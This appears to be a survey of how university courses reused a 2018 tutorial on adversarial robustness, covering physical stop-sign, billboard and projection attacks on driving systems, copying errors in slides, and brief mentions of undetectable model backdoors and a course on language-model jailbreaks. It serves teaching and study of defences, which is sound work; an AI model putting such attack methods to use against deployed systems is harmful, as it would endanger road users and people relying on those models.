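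Gu's largest addition was a set of physical attacks, which matter more for driving than changes to single pixels. To fool a classifier with a real stop sign, an attacker needs one perturbation that works from many angles and in different light. The attacker can take k photographs of the sign and minimise

λ‖M·δ‖ + (1/k) · Σ ℓ(hθ(xᵢ + M·δ), y_target)

Here xᵢ is the i-th photograph, and the mask M confines the changes to patches that could pass for vandalism. λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping the change small, so the problem has no fixed limit ε on its size.

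Gu points out that two other attacks in the lecture do not limit the norm of δ. DeepBillboard computes a picture for a roadside billboard that misdirects a car's steering in every frame as the car drives past. It assumes that human drivers pay no attention to billboards. In the other attack, someone projects an image of a pedestrian or a road sign where people are unlikely to look, so that the car reacts as if it were real. Students therefore saw perturbation sets based on what people notice, which the notes do not include.

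The next year, Gu's *L3.2 Adversarial Attacks* (2022) dropped exact verification and relaxations but kept attacks and adversarial training. Gu's winter 2023 course page, *Algorithms and Systems for Autonomous Vehicles*, still lists the tutorial next to the lecture on attacks. Students also attacked a traffic-sign classifier in a lab in both 2021 and 2023, though neither course page links that lab to Kolter and Madry's notebooks.

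### Slides, pictures and code elsewhere

The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 5* (2024), from the course Trustworthy Machine Learning, credits the tutorial on eight of its 40 slides. These cover PGD, FGSM, their results and targeted attacks. The course covered adversarial training in the next lecture and formal verification in two or three later ones. The lecture also credits the teaching slides of Eric Wong, who developed certified training with Kolter. Penn is therefore a less independent case than the others, whose materials show no such connection to Kolter or Madry.

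In *CSCI 699*, a course on trustworthy machine learning at the University of Southern California, Sharan (2025) opened with an example adapted from the notes, in which a pig is misclassified as an airliner, and later showed one of the notes' pictures of FGSM. In the second lecture, Sharan adapted the notes' formulation of exact verification for a network with one hidden layer and used another of their pictures to introduce data poisoning. Sharan then went well beyond the notes, covering randomized smoothing and SmoothLLM, which applies a similar idea to language models. The lecture also covered backdoors that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an auditor cannot detect by sending a model inputs and checking its outputs.

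Volkan Cevher's 2022 lecture in the EPFL course EE-556, Mathematics of Data, borrows very little from the tutorial notes. In 39 slides, Cevher credits them for one picture of MNIST digits before and after FGSM. The mathematics comes from a broader course on optimization, in which adversarial training is one of several min-max problems. Cevher also tells students that the usual name "projected gradient descent" is incorrect, and calls the method proximal gradient ascent.

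Cevher also extends the min-max idea to classes. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in the lecture has an average robust accuracy of 51%, but only 23.5% on its worst class. Cevher's remedy is to minimise the loss of the worst class instead of the average loss over all classes. By 2023, Cevher had moved FGSM to an appendix and dropped the borrowed picture from the main lecture.

The Weizmann Institute's course on deep learning for computer vision used the notes' MNIST example of FGSM in two successive years. Haim credited the website on the slide and added experiments with FGSM and PGD, as well as material on black-box attacks and generating images with robust classifiers.

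The only documented reuse of the tutorial's code is a notebook for a short lecture in Columbia's ELEN E6040, Neural Networks & Deep Learning Research. Its author, mythrandire, wrote it for students who already knew optimization theory, using code picked from the notes, and called the result a "watered down version". It includes a picture of a cat to attack and four saved models, which let students with slow computers skip the training.

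| Course | Institution | Year | What the teacher took | Kind of reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.883, Science of Deep Learning | MIT (Madry's own course) | 2018, revised later | Link to the website | Reading-list link |
| ELEN E6040 | Columbia | 2020 | Code for attacks and adversarial training | Code |
| Algorithms and Systems for Autonomous Vehicles | Umeå | 2021 | Attacks, exact verification, relaxations, training | Whole lecture |
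| Same course | Umeå | 2022 | Attacks and training | Whole lecture |
| Same course | Umeå | 2023 | Link beside the lecture on attacks | Reading-list link |
| Deep Learning for Computer Vision | Weizmann Institute | 2021, 2022 | FGSM example on MNIST | Borrowed figure |
| EE-556, Mathematics of Data | EPFL | 2022 | Picture of digits under FGSM | Borrowed figure |
| Trustworthy Machine Learning | Pennsylvania | 2024 | Eight slides on attacks | Borrowed slides |
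| CSCI 699, Trustworthy ML | Southern California | 2025 | Pictures, and the exact verification problem | Borrowed figures, adapted derivation |

Teachers mostly used the material on attacks. Only Gu and Sharan used the part on exact verification, and Gu dropped it after a year. Several courses cover linear models, but none credits the notes for that material. Cevher derives the worst perturbation independently, Sharan sends students to the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, and Gu states the result without the details. The linear chapter may suit self-study better than lectures.

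### Mistakes in the copies

Gu's 2021 and 2022 title slides label the source an "ICML 2018 tutorial". The 2021 page for Gu and Prorok's course, *Algorithms and Systems for Autonomous Vehicles*, correctly lists it as a NeurIPS tutorial, as does the 2023 page. Gu probably repeated the mistake by reusing the old title slide. It does little harm because the website's address is on the same line.

Haim's slides at the Weizmann Institute contain a more confusing mistake. The slide that credits the notes gives a test error of 98.7% and an FGSM error of 40.0%, which would mean that the attack made the network much more accurate. A later table in the same deck lists 98.7% as the accuracy. The 40.0% could also be a mislabelled accuracy, because the table gives 40.7% accuracy under FGSM, or it could be a real error rate, since Sharan reports an FGSM error of 41.7% for an ordinary MNIST network. Haim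 used the same slide the following year.

The most misleading copy is a table in Sharan's first lecture. It lists a clean error of 0.9% and an FGSM error of 2.6% for a robust MNIST network. The table directly follows a training loop that uses FGSM, so students would likely assume that FGSM training produced these results. But the figures match those of Kolter and Madry's robust network, which they trained on PGD examples. Haim trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples, and its error was 6.0% under FGSM and 10.0% under PGD. Haim's network may differ in other ways, but the results suggest that Sharan's table makes FGSM training look too good. Sharan corrects this impression later in the lecture with CIFAR-10 results, where PGD fools the FGSM-trained network on every image.

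In 2022 Gu added a mathematical mistake by claiming, on a slide marked "Important", that maximising the cross-entropy loss is equivalent to minimising the score of the true class. This is false because the loss depends on the differences between scores. Suppose the true class has a score of 10 and the only other class has 8. A perturbation that lowers them to 7 and 4 reduces the true class's score but widens the gap from 2 to 3, which lowers the loss from 0.13 to 0.05. An attacker who followed the slide here would make the network more confident in the right answer. The formula for targeted attacks on the same slide is correct, because it uses the difference between two scores.

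Such a mistake can matter a great deal in this course. Gu tells students in the 2023 introduction, *L1.1 Introduction and Overview*, that there is no textbook and that all exam questions come from the slides.

Teachers repeated one claim about verification that was already out of date. Gu wrote in 2021 that standard solvers can handle about 100 hidden units, depending on the problem, and Sharan wrote in 2025 that they do not scale beyond a few hundred. The similar wording suggests that both took the limit from Kolter's part of the tutorial. But in 2017 Tjeng and colleagues had used such a solver to verify a network with more than 100,000 ReLUs. A limit of a few hundred units is a reasonable warning for networks trained without regard to verification, but it is wrong as a general limit.

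Some of the courses also omit conditions of Danskin's theorem. Sharan states the gradient formula without any conditions. Gu keeps the warning that the maximum must be exact but omits the condition that only one perturbation may attain it. Madry and colleagues also omit that condition in the MIT notes, so the omission did not start with the courses that copied the material. Cevher includes the condition and marks the stronger claim in Madry's 2017 paper as "proven wrong!". All four courses use the same training loop.

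Other omissions are too common to trace to the notes. Gu, Sharan, Cevher and Haim all define the perturbation set without requiring valid pixel values. Kolter and Madry also omit this requirement in their code, as do Madry and colleagues in the earlier MIT lecture.

### Courses that used other material

Many teachers evidently taught adversarial robustness without the tutorial. Arulraj (2019) based *Lecture #20*, a Georgia Tech lecture on adversarial training, on one by Ian Goodfellow. In fall 2021, another course at Columbia University had students read the original papers on FGSM and PGD, then papers on verification. *Adversarial Examples for ML*, a notebook for a guest lecture, also uses MNIST but defines its own small network.

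The University of Idaho's 2020 *CS502 Adversarial Machine Learning Syllabus* requires students to read a survey and a paper on another form of adversarial training, and makes the 2017 paper by Madry and colleagues optional. The course's first lecture borrows a picture from a competing tutorial by Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and Bo Li. By 2024, Vakanski's *Lecture 1 Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning* also covered attacks on language models. It lists adversarial training and robust optimization as separate defences, whereas Kolter and Madry present adversarial training as a way of doing robust optimization. At the University of Oslo, Alexander Binder's 2021 lecture *Adversarial attacks* classifies attacks by type and covers defences at the end.

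Newer syllabuses divide the subject in different ways. A fall 2026 course at Swarthmore College starts with threat models and then assigns the papers by Goodfellow and Madry and their colleagues. Dartmouth's *COSC 189.40 Topics in Adversarial Machine Learning* still focuses on "classical (non-generative)" models, but students read and discuss recent research papers. Teachers still use the original ideas, but they can assign the papers without the tutorial notes.

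In *CY 4100* at Northeastern University, Oprea (2025) gave much less time to the older attacks. The tentative schedule has one session on adversarial examples, with a 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner as required reading, one on poisoning, and one on privacy attacks against ordinary models. Twelve sessions cover language models and the agents built on them, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The tutorial isn't on the reading list, but the required reading includes a paper Kolter co-wrote with Zou and others on jailbreaks, which the 2018 notes do not cover.

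### What the count can support

Comparing the number of courses that use the notes with the number that don't would be meaningless, because neither group is a random sample. The known users are teachers who put their slides online and credited their sources. Other teachers keep material on password-protected sites. Gu published the lectures but kept the 2021 lab on such a site. All the documented courses are in the United States, Europe or Israel and have slides in English, although readers have summarised the notes in Chinese and Korean.

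A teacher may also show the pig in a lecture without listing the notes as reading, so their absence from a syllabus does not prove that the course ignored them. Zhu lists the tutorial among the references in a set of introductory slides, but these seem to be for a research talk rather than a course. The term of Gu and Prorok's 2022 course is unclear, because its page has "Spring 2022" in the heading but the 2023 page lists the previous offering as "Fall 2022".

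In the documented cases, several teachers with no evident connection to Kolter or Madry found the material useful, and one was still using it almost seven years after the tutorial. These cases don't show what share of courses use the notes, whether use is rising or falling, or how much students learned from them. Estimating the share would require asking the teachers of a random sample of courses for their slides.
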